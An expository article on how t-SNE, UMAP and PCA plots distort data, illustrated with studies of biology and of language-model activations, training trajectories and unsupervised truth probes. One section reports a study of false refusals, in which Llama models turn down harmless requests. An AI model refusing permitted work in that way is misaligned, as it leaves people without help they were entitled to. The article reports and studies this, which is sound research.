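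Much of the large-scale arrangement that survives comes from the starting layout. In 2019, a comparison by Becht and colleagues recommended UMAP for its global structure and its consistency. Kobak and Linderman re-ran that comparison and traced UMAP's supposed advantage to its informed starting layout. They measured how well plotted distances correlated with the original ones, and how closely a plot of 200,000 randomly chosen cells reproduced those cells' positions in a plot of the whole dataset. The table shows two of their three datasets.

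| Method and start | Distances, T cells | Distances, mouse atlas | Repeatability, T cells | Repeatability, mouse atlas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMAP, informed | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| UMAP, random | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| t-SNE, informed | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| t-SNE, random | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.06 |

An informed start makes both t-SNE and UMAP maps more reproducible and better at preserving the original distances. But a reproducible map can still distort those distances. On the mouse atlas, t-SNE with an informed start produces almost the same arrangement on every run (0.92), yet its distances barely follow the original ones (0.28).

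Despite this result, UMAP still has a reputation for preserving global relationships better than t-SNE. Ning and colleagues gave this as their reason for choosing it to plot LLaMa-7B.

### The elephant dispute

Biologists have measured the distortion on real data, but they disagree about what it implies. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the full gene data with its 30 nearest in the plot. They used Jaccard distance, which here is the fraction of all the cells on the two lists that appear on only one. The average was consistently above 0.7, so a typical cell kept fewer than about 14 of its 30 neighbours.

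The plots preserved larger distances no better. Rankings of cell types by their distance from one another in the plots had a correlation of at most 0.4 with the rankings in the full data, and some were reversed. In small groups of cells that were all equally far from one another in the full data, the UMAP plot scattered the cells in the same way whether those distances were short or long.

In their best-known demonstration, Chari and Pachter trained a neural network to arrange cells in the outline of an elephant while preserving the original distances as well as possible. They then measured how well the elephant, t-SNE and UMAP plots preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within each type. The elephant plot did about as well as the other two.

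Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced these scores but objected that both measure only distances, which t-SNE and UMAP are not designed to preserve. When they predicted each cell's type from its ten nearest neighbours in the plot, they were right more than 90 per cent of the time with t-SNE and UMAP, and less than 62 per cent with PCA or the elephant. The type labels came from clustering the gene data, which might have biased the comparison, so they repeated it on simulated cells with known types and found that only t-SNE and UMAP separated the types.

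The two sides agree that t-SNE and UMAP plots lose most of each cell's nearest neighbours. Even by Lause and colleagues' count, every plot lost more than 60 per cent of the ten nearest. The neighbours in the plot are usually still fairly close in the full data and of the same type. Lause and colleagues also accept that the plots distort distances, and they advise against any quantitative analysis of the plotted positions. The remaining disagreement is about exploration. Chari and Pachter consider the plots counterproductive even for a first look at the data, while Lause and colleagues recommend them for forming hypotheses that researchers then test in the full data.

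The elephant plot is a good argument against reading meaning into the distances between clusters or the spread within them, but a poor one against using a plot to see which cells group together, because the elephant plot shows those groups poorly.

### Why warnings have had little effect

Guides to reading t-SNE plots have existed since 2016, and a similar guide for UMAP appeared in 2019. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2025) examined whether people follow such advice. It reviewed 136 papers on visual analytics, the field that builds interactive charts for analysing data. t-SNE appeared in 75 of them and UMAP in 31.

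One survey sorted what papers did with their plots into seven tasks and used earlier benchmarks to decide which methods suit each one. It classed t-SNE and UMAP as suitable for finding a point's neighbours, clusters and outliers. It classed them as unsuitable for comparing distances between points, distances between clusters or the density of clusters, and for judging how well known classes separate, but the papers used them for these tasks too. t-SNE had the most cases of misuse, while UMAP had the highest ratio of misuse to use among the four common methods. About 44 per cent of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method. The pattern changed little when the survey left out papers that predate the guides to using these methods.

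These counts record mismatches between method and task, so they don't show how many conclusions were wrong. The list of suitable tasks is also debatable. Jeon and colleagues include identifying outliers because participants in an earlier user study did this most easily with t-SNE and UMAP plots, but Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE cannot show an extreme outlier as extreme.

Jeon and colleagues also interviewed 12 researchers who use these methods. Eight had tuned the settings by hand to get a plot that was attractive or easy to interpret, with well-separated clusters. This is risky because a low enough perplexity can produce separate clusters from noise. Three used UMAP because they thought reviewers might object to anything else, and two had asked ChatGPT for a recommendation.

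Jeon and colleagues then asked eight specialists in dimensionality reduction why the warnings had failed. Five blamed the excellent free software for t-SNE and UMAP, which is easier to find and run than software for the alternatives. Two said that even the surveys meant to teach proper use are too difficult for beginners. Jeon and colleagues conclude, somewhat reluctantly, that software should choose the method and settings for a given task.

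### A serpent with a spacing fin

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, used UMAP to follow a very small language model (two layers, 3 million parameters) through its training. They plotted 260,000 tokens, representing each by 16 numbers called susceptibilities, one per attention head, rather than by its activations. To measure a susceptibility, they perturbed the head's weights slightly and recorded how the model's overall error and its error on that token varied together. A negative value suggests that the head helps to predict the token, and a positive value suggests that it hinders the prediction.

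The UMAP plot shows a long, thin body with coloured bands for different kinds of token, which Wang and colleagues call the rainbow serpent. Its length reflects real structure in the data, since PC1 explains 95.2 per cent of the variance and runs from tokens that most heads support to tokens that most heads oppose. PC2 explains 2.6 per cent and separates word endings from tokens that the model can predict by copying an earlier sequence. The serpent thickens in this direction when the copying mechanism forms. PCA also shows this change, with PC2's share of the variance among the copyable tokens rising from 2.3 to 6.4 per cent over that period.

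The serpent also has a fin, made of spaces, line breaks and similar tokens that follow other spaces. Tokens further out on the fin tend to follow longer runs of spaces. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has a previously unknown structure for counting spaces. In a plot of the first three principal components, however, the same tokens form a dense cluster in the middle of the serpent's head instead of a fin.

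Wang and colleagues chose UMAP because it is fast and represents local structure accurately. They also argue that there is no strong case for plotting PC3 and leaving out the next three components, since PC3 explains 0.58 per cent of the variance, PC4 0.33, PC5 0.28 and PC6 0.22. They infer that the fin lies in PC4 and beyond. This is plausible, so the fin's absence from the three-component plot is only weak evidence against it.

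The UMAP plot does not reliably show how far the fin sticks out in the original data. After rescaling, each of the 16 columns has a variance of 1, so the total variance is 16, and the variance along PC4 is 0.053. If the fin contained 1 per cent of the tokens, its average position on PC4 could be at most about 2.3 units from that of the other tokens. The standard deviation along PC1 is 3.9, so a fin that long would be conspicuous in the original data. The fin could also be a tenth as long, and the UMAP plot would not reliably show the difference.

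Wang and colleagues knew about UMAP's faults and ran several checks. They varied n_neighbors from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000 and dismissed any feature that did not appear at every setting. They found a fin in three more models, trained from different random starts. They also averaged the susceptibilities of spacing tokens without UMAP, and found that these averages shift as the run of preceding spaces gets longer. This last check is the most valuable, because it shows in the original 16 numbers that the model treats these tokens differently. The check does not settle whether the tokens form a distinct group or the far end of a gradual change. Wang and colleagues also say they have no complete explanation of how the counting would work.

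The account of how the fin grows is less well supported. In the main model, the spacing tokens break away from the body during training and later reattach, first at one end and then at the other. Raising n_neighbors from 45 to 125 did not remove the gap. But only one of the other three models showed a similar break, and UMAP represents gaps poorly.

Wang and colleagues drew the PC1 and PC2 lines that cross the serpent by placing points along each component and running them through a UMAP already fitted to the real data. When Chari and Pachter ran evenly spread random points through a UMAP fitted to cell data, the points took on a structure like that of the cell data. The PC1 and PC2 lines may therefore follow the serpent's body more closely than they should. Wang and colleagues advise caution about the serpent's geometry and note that the fin's prominence probably depends on how their model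 splits text into tokens.

### A map of addition

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 10,000 problems, each adding three 10-digit numbers, to the language model Qwen3-4B. They recorded the last layer's activation, a list of 2,560 numbers, at the fifth digit of the answer. Their UMAP plot has a cluster for each of the ten digits the model can write. Each cluster contains three strands, one for each possible carry from the columns to the right (0, 1 or 2).

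The strands connect from one cluster to the next. If the digits in a column add up to 11, the correct digit to write is 1, 2 or 3, depending on the carry. Wen and colleagues call the path through these three strands an iso-raw-sum trajectory. Wrong answers mostly lie in the sparse regions between strands, as if the model had not computed a definite carry.

The PCA plot shows only the grouping by digit. Its two components explain 9.8 and 8.2 per cent of the variance, and Wen and colleagues take the missing strands as a sign that the structure is nonlinear. But a plot that omits 82 per cent of the variance can also miss linear structure. Their linear probes identify the carry with 96.8 per cent accuracy and the last digit of the column sum with 98.6 per cent, so much of this structure must be linear. As with the fin, UMAP may show more than a PCA plot simply because it uses all the dimensions.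 Plotting later components would be an easy way to check.

t-SNE shows the same digit clusters and strands as UMAP. Wen and colleagues call this strong evidence that the trajectories are an intrinsic feature of the activations. They also report a score called trustworthiness, which is 0.9953 for the UMAP plot, 0.9907 for t-SNE and 0.8633 for PCA.

### What a trustworthiness of 0.9953 means

Trustworthiness penalises false neighbours, which are points among the k nearest to a given point in the plot but not in the original data. Let Uₖ(i) be the false neighbours of point i, and let r(i, j) be the rank of point j among i's neighbours in the original data, with 1 for the nearest. For n points, the score is

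T(k) = 1 − [2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1))] × Σᵢ Σⱼ∈Uₖ(i) (r(i, j) − k)

Each false neighbour adds a penalty equal to the number of places it ranks below the true top k. The factor in front scales the penalties so that the worst possible score is 0.

With k = 50 and 10,000 points, Wen and colleagues' scores correspond to an average miss of about 47 places per plotted neighbour for UMAP, 92 for t-SNE and 1,357 for PCA. So points that appear together in the UMAP and t-SNE plots mostly come from the same small region of activation space, while PCA often puts unrelated points side by side. This supports treating the strands as groups of similar activations.

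The scores do not show that the plots keep the exact neighbours. A plot that replaced every point's 50 nearest neighbours with the next 50 would have no correct neighbours, yet it would score 0.9974, which is better than either method's score.

Trustworthiness scores also don't measure the gaps between clusters. Moving two clusters ten times further apart leaves the score unchanged if each has more than 50 points. Splitting a cluster in two lowers the score very little, because trustworthiness doesn't penalise separating true neighbours, and most points still have plenty of others nearby in their own half. Wen and colleagues prefer UMAP partly because they think it preserves global continuity better, but a score based on 50 neighbours can't support that. PCA's lower score isn't surprising, since PCA isn't designed to preserve neighbours.

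### Does t-SNE confirm UMAP?

A second method adds evidence only if it fails on different datasets from the first. Suppose t-SNE and UMAP each produce false strands in 10 per cent of datasets. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 1 per cent of datasets. If t-SNE made nine in ten of the same errors as UMAP, both would be wrong in 9 per cent, and the second plot would add almost no evidence.

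A large overlap between t-SNE and UMAP is likely. The exact weights that they give to a point's nearest neighbours hardly matter, so they differ mainly in the constant Z. If the neighbours in the data are close by chance, or because of some incidental feature of the texts, both methods will use the same misleading information and draw much the same clusters. Chari and Pachter raise a similar objection in biology, where researchers use a UMAP plot to validate clusters even though common software computes both the plot and the clusters from the same neighbour graph.

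The agreement between the t-SNE and UMAP plots is still useful because, as Damrich and colleagues point out, the two methods often produce very different plots of the same data, which can suggest conflicting interpretations. Strands that appear in both plots are therefore unlikely to be a product of UMAP's weak repulsion. But the agreement doesn't show that Wen and colleagues have interpreted the neighbours correctly.

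Their better evidence comes from the model's errors rather than a plot. They define a column's carry potential as what the columns to its right contribute before rounding down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the hundreds column receives 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51, so the carry is 1. If the model estimates this number with a little noise, it should make most of its mistakes when the potential is close to a whole number, and it does. A formula with a single noise parameter fits the error rates with an R² of 0.80. However, a model that looked only one or two columns ahead would also tend to fail in these cases, so the result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

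Wen and colleagues also measured distances in all 2,560 dimensions. Among activations with the same column sum, the distance from the middle strand grows as the potential moves away from it in either direction, except on trajectories that would have to cross from 9 to 0. This shows that the ordering along a trajectory doesn't come from UMAP.

Their steering experiment is harder to interpret. They took the direction from the average activation of one strand to that of the next and added multiples of it to individual activations. In their four examples, two correct answers changed digit at a multiple of about 0.5, while two errors near the boundary changed at 0.1 and 0.3. But the two strands differ in the digit the model writes as well as in the carry, and the last layer feeds directly into the choice of digit. Moving an activation towards the strand for 5 should therefore favour a 5 whether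 or not the model represents the carry there.

The strands inside a digit cluster are ambiguous in a similar way. For correct answers, any two of the column sum, the carry and the written digit determine the third. Three strands within the cluster for 5 could therefore reflect the carry, or just the column sum, which the model can compute from the digits it is given. Wrong answers help to separate these possibilities. On a set in which half the answers were wrong, a small neural network recovered the column sum, which has 28 possible values, from the activation 89 per cent of the time. This fits Wen and colleagues' view that the model usually adds the column correctly and makes its mistakes on the carry.

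## Random walks that PCA draws as smooth curves

PCA can produce an orderly shape from a random process when the points form a sequence, such as a network's weights at successive training steps or a token's activations at successive layers. This can happen even though PCA has no perplexity setting, neighbour graph or random start, and never exaggerates a distance.

Two researchers encountered this effect while sampling the weights of a small network trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Their sampler repeatedly nudged the weights, partly in the direction that reduced the network's error and partly at random. The sampler appeared unbiased on every overall measurement, but when they plotted its path on the first two principal components, they saw strange, orderly curves. They concluded that the sampler must be biased along some directions that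 didn't affect the measurements, and one of them warned other users of such samplers.

Later, the same researcher applied PCA to pure random walks, in which every step goes in a random direction regardless of the steps before it. A walk in 5 dimensions looked random in the plot. With 250 points in 25 dimensions, some order appeared, and in 500 dimensions the plot showed a smooth arch. The sampler's curves were slightly more elaborate than this arch, so a pure random walk may not explain them completely, but they were no longer good evidence of a hidden bias.

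### A walk along the edges of a cube

The arch doesn't require randomness. PCA also produces one from a walk along three edges of a cube, from one corner to the opposite one, with a right-angled turn at each corner in between.

| | Position in the cube | Position in the PCA plot |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0, 0) | (−0.85, 0.35) |
| After step 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (−0.35, −0.35) |
| After step 2 | (1, 1, 0) | (0.35, −0.35) |
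| After step 3 | (1, 1, 1) | (0.85, 0.35) |

PC1 explains 68 per cent of the variance and PC2 explains 20 per cent. PC1 increases at every step, while PC2 falls, stays level and rises again. The plot looks as if one quantity progresses steadily while another dips in the middle, but the data consist only of three steps at right angles to one another.

A random walk in many dimensions keeps much the same shape as it gets longer, because two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. In 4,096 dimensions, the angle between them typically differs from a right angle by about one degree. If each step has length 1, Pythagoras' theorem then makes the squared distance between two positions roughly equal to the number of steps between them. In a 100-step walk, the middle position is about 7.1 from both the start and the end, which are about 10 apart. These three positions form a triangle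 with a nearly right angle at the middle, so they cannot lie on a line, and a plot that roughly preserves their distances has to bend.

The distance between the positions at any two given steps is nearly the same in all such walks. A PCA plot depends only on these distances, apart from flips, so every walk gives practically the same curve. The curve contains no information about where a particular walk went.

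### Why the components are cosines

*High Dimensional Random Walks Can Appear Low Dimensional* (Moore and Ahmed, 2017) derives the principal components of random walks in infinitely many dimensions. For a walk with m positions, let A be the m × m matrix of dot products between the centred positions. Apart from a constant factor, A has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the covariance matrix that PCA normally uses. The eigenvectors of A, suitably scaled, are the coordinates of the points in the plot.

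A walk is a running sum of its steps, and taking differences undoes a sum. The matrix that undoes A (its pseudo-inverse) therefore consists of differences. For four positions, it is:

```
 1  −1   0   0
−1   2  −1   0
 0  −1   2  −1
 0   0  −1   1
```

Away from the ends, this matrix turns a list of values f(1), …, f(m) into 2f(t) − f(t−1) − f(t+1). Try f(t) = cos(θ(t − ½)), with θ = πk/m for a whole number k. Since cos(a − b) + cos(a + b) = 2 cos a cos b,

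2f(t) − f(t−1) − f(t+1) = (2 − 2 cos θ) f(t)

The first and last rows give the same multiple of f for these values of θ, so the cosine is an eigenvector. A has the same eigenvectors, with inverted eigenvalues:

λₖ = 1 / (2 − 2 cos(πk/m)) ≈ m² / (π²k²)

The approximation holds when k is much smaller than m. All the eigenvalues together add up to (m² − 1)/6, so in a long walk component k explains a share of

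(m² / π²k²) / (m² / 6) = 6 / (π²k²)

| Component | Variance explained | Course over the walk | Turning points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 | 60.8% | half a wave | none |
| PC2 | 15.2% | one wave | 1/2 |
| PC3 | 6.8% | one and a half waves | 1/3, 2/3 |
| PC4 | 3.8% | two waves | 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 |

The first two components account for 76 per cent of the variance and the first twelve for 95 per cent, even though the walk is equally likely to step in any direction. A random walk therefore produces a high share for PC1 and PC2, which readers would normally take as a sign that the plot omits little.

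The arch follows from the cosines. Let φ = πt/m, which runs from 0 to π over the walk. The position on component k is proportional to √λₖ, and hence to 1/k, so with suitable units PC1 is x = cos φ and PC2 is

y = ½ cos 2φ = x² − ½

Plotting PC2 against PC1 gives a parabola, plotting PC3 against PC1 gives an S-shaped cubic, and other pairs give more elaborate figures. All of these are Lissajous curves, the paths of a point that oscillates horizontally at one frequency and vertically at another. Ecologists call the parabola a horseshoe, and they see it when they plot field sites along a gradient such as altitude.

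The result also holds in less than ideal conditions. In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018), a simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions differed from the predicted cosines by less than the width of the plotted lines. The same shapes also appeared when the steps favoured some directions over others. Moore and Ahmed found that PC1's average share stays near 61 per cent whatever the length of the walk or the number of dimensions, although individual walks vary more when there are few dimensions.

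### Training runs and weight samplers

Researchers had already used PCA to plot how a network's weights change during training, and had noted that most of the variance lay in the first two components. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared such plots with random walks. They trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, and recorded those weights over 1,500 consecutive steps at the beginning, middle and end of training. To make PCA feasible, they projected the weights into 30,000 random dimensions.

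In the middle of training, the plots looked almost identical to those of a random walk, except that PC1 had more variance and the ends of the parabola turned slightly outward. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein take these differences as a sign that the network moves in a consistent direction over long stretches. But even when a strong, steady drift accounts for PC1, the remaining motion can be a random walk, and PC2 then still turns halfway through, so evidence that PC1 reflects real progress doesn't show that PC2 does.

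They also analysed a walk with a pull towards a minimum, which is closer to what a weight sampler does. At each step, the pull removes a fraction α of the distance to the minimum. A walk that starts at the minimum behaves like a free one for about 1/(2α) steps. Then the pull balances the random motion, and the walk wanders at a nearly constant distance from the minimum without returning to it. Over 1,000 steps, the plots were almost identical to a free walk's at α = 0.0001, began to differ visibly at 0.001 and were unrecognisable at 0.1.

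If the pull is weaker in some directions than in others, the weakest directions dominate the PCA plot. An arch in a sampler's path may therefore come from a run that was too short for the weights to settle in those directions, rather than from the hidden bias that the two researchers suspected.

Weights can also change a lot without much effect on what a network does. In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) measured how the squared distance from a given point in training grows with the number of steps since. It grows in proportion to the number of steps for a random walk (an exponent of 1) and to the square of that number for steady movement in a straight line (an exponent of 2). Late in the training of five Pythia language models, the exponents were 0.83 to 1.1 for the weights, but only 0.15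 to 0.33 for the log-probabilities that the models gave to 10,000 texts. Something similar could explain why the sampler's measurements stayed steady while its weights traced a curve.

### Influenza, genetic maps and brain recordings

Influenza research led Moore and Ahmed to study random walks. Immunologists map strains of the virus by how well antibodies against one strain work against another. Predictions from a two-dimensional map of H3N2 strains had a correlation of about 80 per cent with measurements that were not used to build it, and adding dimensions hardly helped. One could easily conclude that the virus evolves in a space of very few dimensions, although the researchers who made the map did not claim this.

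Moore and Ahmed ran the same procedure on artificial data from a random walk in 100 dimensions, and using more than two dimensions again brought no improvement. They estimated from how distances between the real strains grow over the years that a random walk in fewer than ten dimensions was unlikely to have produced them. Accurate predictions on held-out data don't show that the data is two-dimensional, because in a random walk the time between two strains is enough to predict how far apart they are.

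In an earlier case from genetics, Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues used PCA from 1978 onward to map human genetic variation across continents, and interpreted gradients and waves in the maps as traces of particular migrations. But people who live near one another tend to be genetically similar even without such migrations, and PCA turns any gradual variation over space into gradients and waves much like those in the maps. The migrations may well have happened, but the waves alone are weak evidence for them. Frichot, Schoville and colleagues (2012) responded in *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation* with a version of PCA that models the similarity between neighbours separately to remove its effect from the maps.

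In neuroscience, Shinn described "phantom oscillations" in 2023. Dyer and Kording (2023) explain in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* that PCA produces these wave-like components from signals that are merely smooth, or that repeat a brief shape at shifted times, even if nothing in the brain oscillates. Very different datasets can have similar components, so it is hard to infer what caused a component.

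### Curves through the layers of a model

In a transformer, the architecture of nearly all language models, each layer adds its output to the activation it received, so the activation at a given layer is a running sum. A model with 32 layers gives 33 positions, counting the starting one, which is plenty to produce the effect. A random walk of this length has 61 per cent of its variance on PC1 and 15 per cent on PC2. Ning and colleagues skipped centring. Without centring, a walk that starts at zero has 81 per cent of its sum of squares on the first component, and the second component peaks a third of the way through.

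The researcher who had misread the sampler's curves had also seen people misread plots of activations by layer. Those people took the arch to show two behaviours, one that develops steadily with depth and another that peaks in the middle layers and returns to its starting level. Both patterns are the cosine curves that a random walk produces along PC1 and PC2.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report such curves in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, a study of false refusals, in which a model turns down a harmless request such as how to "smash" an exam. They recorded the activation of each prompt's last token at every layer, pooled the activations from many prompts and applied PCA. In three Llama models, the points formed smooth curves with the layers in order. They interpret these curves as a structure that earlier methods had not revealed.

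A running sum of random outputs would also produce a smooth curve with the layers in order, so the curve's shape needs no further explanation. But if each prompt took its own independent walk, the walks would be nearly perpendicular and share no components, so different prompts would not follow the same curve. The common curve therefore indicates that each layer adds something similar for different prompts.

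Liu and colleagues' conclusions about safety training depend less on the smooth curves. They compared the direction of PC3 in models fine-tuned on different proportions of safety data with its direction in a model fine-tuned on none. As the proportion rose to 100 per cent, the similarity of the two directions fell from 1 to 0.75, and the rate of false refusals rose from 63 to 97 per cent. This is a correlation, and PC3 could have turned for reasons unrelated to refusals. They also tried an intervention, which gives better evidence and does not depend on the curves meaning anything. When they added a training penalty against concentrating the variance in a few components, false refusals fell by more than 35 percentage points.

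### When a turning point may mean something

A researcher who studies how networks develop during training replied to the warning about random walks. The researcher argued that if a network develops in stages, PC1 tends to become a "developmental clock", which tracks progress rather than elapsed time. PC2 then tends to turn at the midpoint of development, even when that is far from the middle of the run, according to the researcher. The researcher had seen this in a few systems but had only part of a proof, and did not claim that turning points generally coincide with abrupt changes in the network.

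A simple case supports only part of this argument. Suppose a random walk takes steps four times as long in the first fifth of a run as in the rest, so that it covers half its total path length in each phase. Repeating the derivation with two step lengths puts the turning point of PC2 exactly where the step length changes, 20 per cent of the way through. The turning point marks a real event, but that event is only a change in step length, because the walk has no preferred direction in either phase.

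Showing that a network switched from one way of solving its task to another requires evidence besides a PCA curve. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) provides some. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues trained small transformers to predict numbers from examples in the prompt. Each prompt followed a hidden rule from a fixed set. A network could memorise the set or learn ridge regression, a standard statistical method that also works for rules outside the set.

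They represented each saved version of a network by its 8,192 predictions on the same inputs, and applied PCA to the saved versions of all the networks together. With few rules, the networks' paths in the plot led straight to memorisation, and with 362 or more rules they ended near ridge regression. With an intermediate number of rules, the paths first bent towards ridge regression and then turned towards memorisation.

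A random walk would not explain why the bend depends on the number of rules, or why the paths bend towards ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues computed ridge regression's position from its formula and left it out of the data for PCA. For networks trained on 16 to 128 rules, the error on unfamiliar rules also fell and then rose again, and measuring that error doesn't involve PCA. Carroll and colleagues caution that PCA of sequences over time requires care.

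If there is no such outside measurement, a researcher can rerun PCA on part of the training run. In a random walk with steps of constant size, PC2 turns at the midpoint of whatever portion is analyzed, so leaving out the last third moves the turning point from one half to one third of the way through the original run. A turning point that reflects a real change in the network should stay near the same training step.

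Another check is to compute the components on the first half of a sequence and measure how much of the second half's variance lies along them. When Moore and Ahmed did this for a random walk in 100 dimensions, PC1 lost most of its apparent importance. When they gave 14 of the dimensions 100 times the variance of the others, those 14 stood out clearly in the second half.

Researchers can also compare a sequence with artificial random walks. *Progressive Cramming* (2026), a paper on compressing text for language models, compared its recorded trajectories with walks that had the same step lengths, but in shuffled order and random directions. For models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, the real trajectories needed only 11 to 18 per cent fewer components than the artificial ones to reach 99 per cent of the variance, so much of their apparent simplicity could come from being running sums. The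 trajectories of an 8-billion-parameter model needed more components than the matching walks, so they had structure that a random walk doesn't explain.

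## PCA shows the most prominent difference, which may not be the one sought

PCA can also mislead when the points are not a sequence. As in the earlier example with four tokens, the plot can leave out a property that has little variance.

Suppose three independent yes/no features are each present in half of the texts. Each feature shifts a model's activations along its own direction, and the three directions are perpendicular. The average activations of texts with and without a feature are 10 units apart for the first feature, 6 for the second and 4 for the third. Every coordinate also has noise with a standard deviation of 1. If a feature's two averages are d apart, each lies d/2 from the overall average, so the feature adds a variance of (d/2)² along its direction.

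| Feature | Distance between classes | Variance added | Accuracy of a linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 25 | 99.99997% |
| B | 6 | 9 | 99.87% |
| C | 4 | 4 | 97.7% |

PC1 and PC2 follow A and B, so the plot has four clusters, and within each cluster the texts with feature C are mixed at random with the texts without it. In the full space, a linear probe can classify texts by C almost as accurately as by A, even though C adds less than a sixth as much variance. The probe's boundary for C lies halfway between the means of the two classes, two standard deviations from each, so noise puts only 2.3 per cent of points on the wrong side.

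The choice of texts also affects which features the plot shows. If a fraction q of the texts have a feature, the feature adds a variance of q(1 − q)d², where d is the distance between texts with and without it. If only one text in a hundred had feature A, A would add 0.99, which is less than B or C adds. The plot would then no longer show A, even though texts with and without it would still be 10 units apart.

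### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to extract a model's knowledge from its activations without labels, because the people who write labels can be wrong. They wrote out each yes-no question twice, once with each answer, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One text is true and the other false, but they have the same topic and nearly the same wording. Subtracting one text's activation from the other's should therefore cancel the large differences between questions that would dominate an ordinary PCA plot.

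The two texts also end in different words, which makes a large difference between their activations. To remove it, Burns and colleagues subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". They expected the main remaining difference to be between true and false texts.

The simpler of their methods runs PCA on the differences between paired activations and answers each question by which side of zero it falls on along PC1. Their main method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a linear probe whose output p, between 0 and 1, stands for the probability that a text is true. With x⁺ for the "Yes" text and x⁻ for the "No" text, training minimises the average over all pairs of

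[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The left-hand term rewards consistency, since it is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The right-hand term rewards confidence, since it is small only when one of the probabilities is close to 0. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The final probability of "Yes" is the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which is 0.85 for the first pair.

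Across ten datasets and five models, CCS answered 71.2 per cent of questions correctly and the PC1 method 70.1 per cent. The models scored 67.2 per cent when asked directly, with a correction for their bias towards one answer, and a probe trained with labels scored 83.7 per cent. Burns and colleagues concluded from the PC1 method's success that truth often lies along a high-variance direction of the paired differences.

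Neither method determines which side of the boundary is "true", so Burns and colleagues scored both assignments and kept the better one. This raises the score expected by chance. Another researcher later found that untrained probes with random directions, scored the same way, averaged 75 per cent on some easy datasets, though CCS did clearly better on them.

Burns and colleagues also found that a probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8 per cent accuracy on the other tasks. When they put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of direct answers from one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while CCS stayed above 82 per cent. Correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model, so the unusual format may have caused the drop. Burns and colleagues noted that the method only works if the model can judge whether a text is true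 and actually does so, and that they had not tried it on models that lie.

### Banana and Shed

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, tested whether these methods find truth or just the most prominent difference. They used the language models Chinchilla (70 billion parameters), T5-11B, and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B fine-tuned to follow instructions. They ran each method with 50 random seeds and compared CCS and PC1 with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.

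In the simplest test by Farquhar and colleagues, each pair consisted of two copies of a film review. One copy ended with the claim that the review's sentiment was positive, and the other with the claim that it was negative. They then added "Banana" to the end of both texts in half the pairs, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the end of both texts in the rest. Since the two texts in a pair got the same word, we might expect subtracting one text's representation from the other's to cancel it.

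On Chinchilla, all three methods classified sentiment well without the extra words. When the words were added, accuracy on sentiment fell to 50 per cent, which is chance. PC1 and k-means sorted the reviews by the added word instead. CCS results varied with the seed, but many of its probes identified the word with 100 per cent accuracy.

The PCA plot of the first three components changed in the same way. With the ordinary prompts, the points clustered by sentiment. With the added words, they clustered mainly by word and more weakly by sentiment, though a probe trained with labels could still detect sentiment. Someone who did not know about the added words would have seen two clear clusters and could easily have mistaken them for the positive and negative reviews.

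Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) repeated the test on Mistral-7B in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*. PC1 got 51 per cent of the sentiments right and CCS 53 per cent, compared with 94 per cent for a probe trained with labels.

The added words did not always determine PC1. When the task was to choose the topic of an encyclopaedia entry from the DBpedia dataset, Chinchilla's PC1 followed the correct answer and PC2 followed the added word, so the PC1 method still worked. The added words also affected T5-FLAN-XXL less than the other two models. If two independent features lie along perpendicular directions, PC1 follows the one with more variance, even if the difference is small, so a slight change to the prompt can switch the method from one feature to the other.

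### Alice's opinion

Real data rarely contain a stray "Banana", so Farquhar and colleagues also tried a more natural distraction. They introduced a character called Alice as an expert on film reviews and inserted "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. All three methods predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment, and CCS did so more consistently than it had predicted the added words. The PCA plot had one main group for each of Alice's opinions, each subdivided by the actual sentiment. T5-FLAN-XXL showed the effect only when the text repeated her view several times.

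Farquhar and colleagues caution that the direction these methods found might encode only whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the word in the final claim, rather than what Alice believes.

In a subtler version, the prompt's worked examples showed that Alice dislikes capitalism and gives the wrong answer whenever a text is about a company, but the prompt never gave her view of the text in question. On Chinchilla, nearly half of the CCS probes gave her wrong answers for companies but were fairly accurate on other topics. PC1 and k-means stayed accurate, but the PCA plot had four clusters, divided both by the correct answer and by whether the text was about a company. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the DBpedia results on three models, where ordinary CCS was accurate, so this result is less secure than the ones from film reviews.

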